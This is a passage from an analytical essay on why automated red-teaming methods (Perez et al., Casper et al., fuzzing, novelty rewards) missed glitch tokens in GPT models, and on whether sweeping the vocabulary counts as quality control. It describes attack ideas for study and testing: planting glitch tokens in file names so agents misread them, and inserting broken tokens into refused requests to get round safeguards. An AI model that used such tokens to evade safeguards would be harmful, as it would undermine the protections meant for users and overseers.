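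Even then, an evaluator has to recognise that the string refers to someone. This should be easier with " gmaxwell", which text-davinci-003 associated with Bitcoin, than with a username that the model connects to nothing. An evaluator that is itself a language model with the same vocabulary as the target may be unable to read the name, or to see that "distribute" is a wrong copy of " SolidGoldMagikarp". Some of the OpenAI models that Land and Bartolo tested could not distinguish a string from their own wrong copy of it.

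A low score also turns an automated search away from these tokens. In one method, Perez and colleagues gave the red model earlier questions as examples to imitate. They picked each question with a probability proportional to

exp(*r* / 0.1)

where *r* is the classifier's score for the answer. An insult with a score of 0.9 gives a weight of e⁹ ≈ 8,100, while "distribute", with a score near 0, gives a weight of about 1. A search that had stumbled on the token would therefore soon have moved on to more offensive material.

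The basic design doesn't make this inevitable. Perez and colleagues allow *r* to be any function of the question and answer, including a short program that looks for social security numbers. If the prompt had asked the model to repeat a string, a program that returned 1 whenever the answer lacked that string would have flagged all five outputs in the table. The researchers could have written this program in minutes if they had thought repetition worth testing.

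### Whether the failures are worth looking for

Land and Bartolo warn that an unexpected under-trained token in the input can break an application built on the model. This matters more as models start to use tools and act as agents, because they then process web pages and other outside data that the developer doesn't control. Citing earlier work, Land and Bartolo add that such tokens might also help an attacker get past a model's safeguards by giving it input unlike anything in its training. They report no such attack of their own.

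Hardly anyone types glitch tokens, so accidents should be rare, but that offers little protection against an attacker, who can choose the input. Someone who wanted an agent to misread a file name could put a glitch token in it. Even accidents add up in a large service. A token that makes up one in 10 million tokens appears 1,000 times in every 10 billion. Most of those appearances would probably cause nothing worse than a wrong word or a confused answer, as in the 2023 cases that made these tokens famous.

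Another reason for indifference is that the cause is ordinary. The commenter who attributed the discovery to hubness saw little in it worth pursuing. But hubness doesn't explain the wrong answers, and a fault with an ordinary cause can still be important. Most software bugs have ordinary causes, including those that attackers exploit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, took almost the opposite view in the same discussion. He praised Rumbelow and Watkins for finding an anomaly inside the model and following it to strange behaviour visible from outside. He saw this as at least the outer edge of a security mindset, the habit of asking how a system might break instead of how it ought to work. In computer security, an oddity that looks harmless is sometimes the first visible sign of a serious weakness, and people have to investigate it to find out.

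Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to follow up some anomalies, but it gives little help in choosing which, and large models produce far more of them than anyone can investigate. A red team that pursued every strange completion would have less time for dangers it already knew about, such as models helping with weapons. The glitch tokens were good candidates for follow-up because the same strings caused trouble repeatedly, and a tester could confirm each one with a single prompt.

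Cost settles much of the dispute. Outside users swept the complete vocabulary for about $90, so failures don't have to be very serious to justify a sweep, though they would have to be considerably worse to justify weeks of a red team's time.

### Searching without a definition of harm

Software testers use a method called fuzzing, which automatically runs a program on large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Many fuzzers track which parts of the code each input reaches and favour inputs that reach new parts. A simple equivalent for a language model would be to include every token in the vocabulary in at least one prompt.

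Such a search would have reached " SolidGoldMagikarp". The half a million questions that Perez and colleagues generated would have been enough to test each entry in GPT-2's vocabulary almost ten times. A program that goes through the list in order needs 50,257 prompts to cover every token, while one that picks tokens at random needs about 573,000 on average. The program must also check the token numbers that the model receives, because the tokenizer may split the same string differently after a space or a quotation mark.

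Exhaustive testing is realistic only for single tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens, so testing could easily miss a fault that required two particular tokens together.

Fuzzing also depends on a clear sign of failure. A conventional program crashes or stops responding, but a language model nearly always produces some text, so the fuzzer needs a way to detect wrong text. In the repeat test, the right answer is known in advance, so a string comparison can check the output without a second language model that might share the fault.

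Another option is to reward novelty. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this in part in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, where they trained a model to write prompts and rewarded it both for drawing harmful output and for writing prompts that differed from others in the same batch. They measured this difference by the cosine distance between the target model's embeddings of the prompts.

Without the second term, one prompt writer produced little except the words "would" and "you" and drew no toxic text. In another experiment, 61 of 100 prompts were identical.

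This kind of novelty would not necessarily lead to glitch tokens, because a search can get the bonus by moving from politics to cooking without using any unusual strings. If the target model maps several glitch tokens to almost the same vector, as GPT-J does, prompts that differ only in which glitch token they contain will look nearly identical. The search would then get little bonus for trying a second one.

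Novelty in the answers is more promising, but only if the search keeps the request fixed and changes only the string. "Distribute" is a common word, and it is strange only because of the request that came before it. The search would then look for strings that the model treats differently from the rest. In the repetition test described earlier, text-davinci-002 gave 99.99% of the probability to the start of "disperse", leaving at most 0.01% for the right answer. The string would have stood out among thousands of ordinary tokens that the model copied correctly.

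Casper and colleagues went further by letting the red team define failure after looking at the model. In their Explore step, they sample the target's outputs, group them with k-means clustering and take examples from each group. In the Establish step, people label the examples, and the researchers train classifiers on the labels. Finally, in the Exploit step, they train a model to write prompts that produce more of the bad outputs.

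Reading a model's output before defining failure can change the definition. Casper and colleagues tried to make text-davinci-002 produce false statements, and expected to label statements as true or false. After reading the model's output, they added a third label for statements that were neither. The prompt generator they trained with these labels raised the share of completions that classifiers rated as false from 30% to 74%.

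For comparison, another prompt writer was trained with classifiers built from an existing set of true and false claims. Those classifiers rated 95% of the resulting completions as false, but the completions were mostly toxic or violent text that made no factual claim, so the search had exploited a weakness in the classifiers rather than in the target model.

Casper and colleagues report no glitch tokens, although both models they tested, GPT-2 XL and text-davinci-002, have them. Their methods were unlikely to find any. They sampled 80,000 sentences from GPT-2 XL without a prompt, and a model almost never writes its own glitch tokens. For text-davinci-002, they used eight short prompts such as "A weird fact:" and discarded any output of fewer than four words. Even if the model had given a one-word answer such as "distribute", the filter would have removed it. The filter made sense for a study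 of false statements, but it shows how a definition of failure can affect which outputs a search keeps before anyone has labelled them.

To find glitch tokens, the Explore step would have to sample inputs as well as outputs. Suppose the researchers had put 20,000 tokens, chosen at random from the vocabulary, into a request to repeat them. About 53 would have been among the 133 that Rumbelow and Watkins called "truly weird":

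20,000 × 133 / 50,257 ≈ 53

Casper and colleagues paid people to label 20,000 statements, so reading this many answers would have been possible. Clustering would have helped if the strange answers had formed their own cluster, because the researchers sample equally from large and small clusters. Rumbelow and Watkins's discovery also began with clustering, but they clustered the vocabulary itself. Casper and colleagues leave to future work the case where testers have no prior idea of what a failure looks like.

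| Search | What it needs to try the tokens | What it needs to recognise the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues' search for offensive answers | A red model that can spell the strings and has a reason to | An insulting answer, or a different score |
| Fuzzing for vocabulary coverage | Only the list of tokens | A repeat test |
| Reward for novelty | A measure that treats rare tokens as new | A comparison with answers about other strings |
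| Casper and colleagues' three steps | Exploration of inputs as well as outputs | A person who reads the answers and sees a pattern |

### Red-teaming or quality control

A vocabulary sweep is more like quality control than red-teaming. The list of inputs is finite, the right answer to each is known, and the tester doesn't have to imagine an opponent. Developers could repeat the same test for every new model. Land and Bartolo recommend checking for under-trained tokens after small training runs and call this a "sanity check".

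Casper and colleagues give another reason to separate red-teaming from token scans. They argue that red-teaming adds little when testers can already identify a failure efficiently, because developers can then filter it out directly. A model's failure to repeat a token is about as easy to identify as any fault in a language model, so once someone has thought of the test, running it doesn't require a red team's skill at finding unexpected inputs.

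This division of labour assumes that people already know about the fault. Before 2023, someone still had to discover that a model might be unable to repeat an entry in its own vocabulary. That took open exploration, which a good red team might do but which would have been a poor fit for a team whose results depended on finding offensive answers.

After the sweep, a red team could also insert the broken tokens into requests that the model normally refuses and see whether it then complies. MLCommons now offers a jailbreak benchmark, which tests whether people can get round a model's safeguards, alongside its safety benchmark. An answer that gave instructions for making a weapon would count as a failure under the existing taxonomy, whatever token had produced it.
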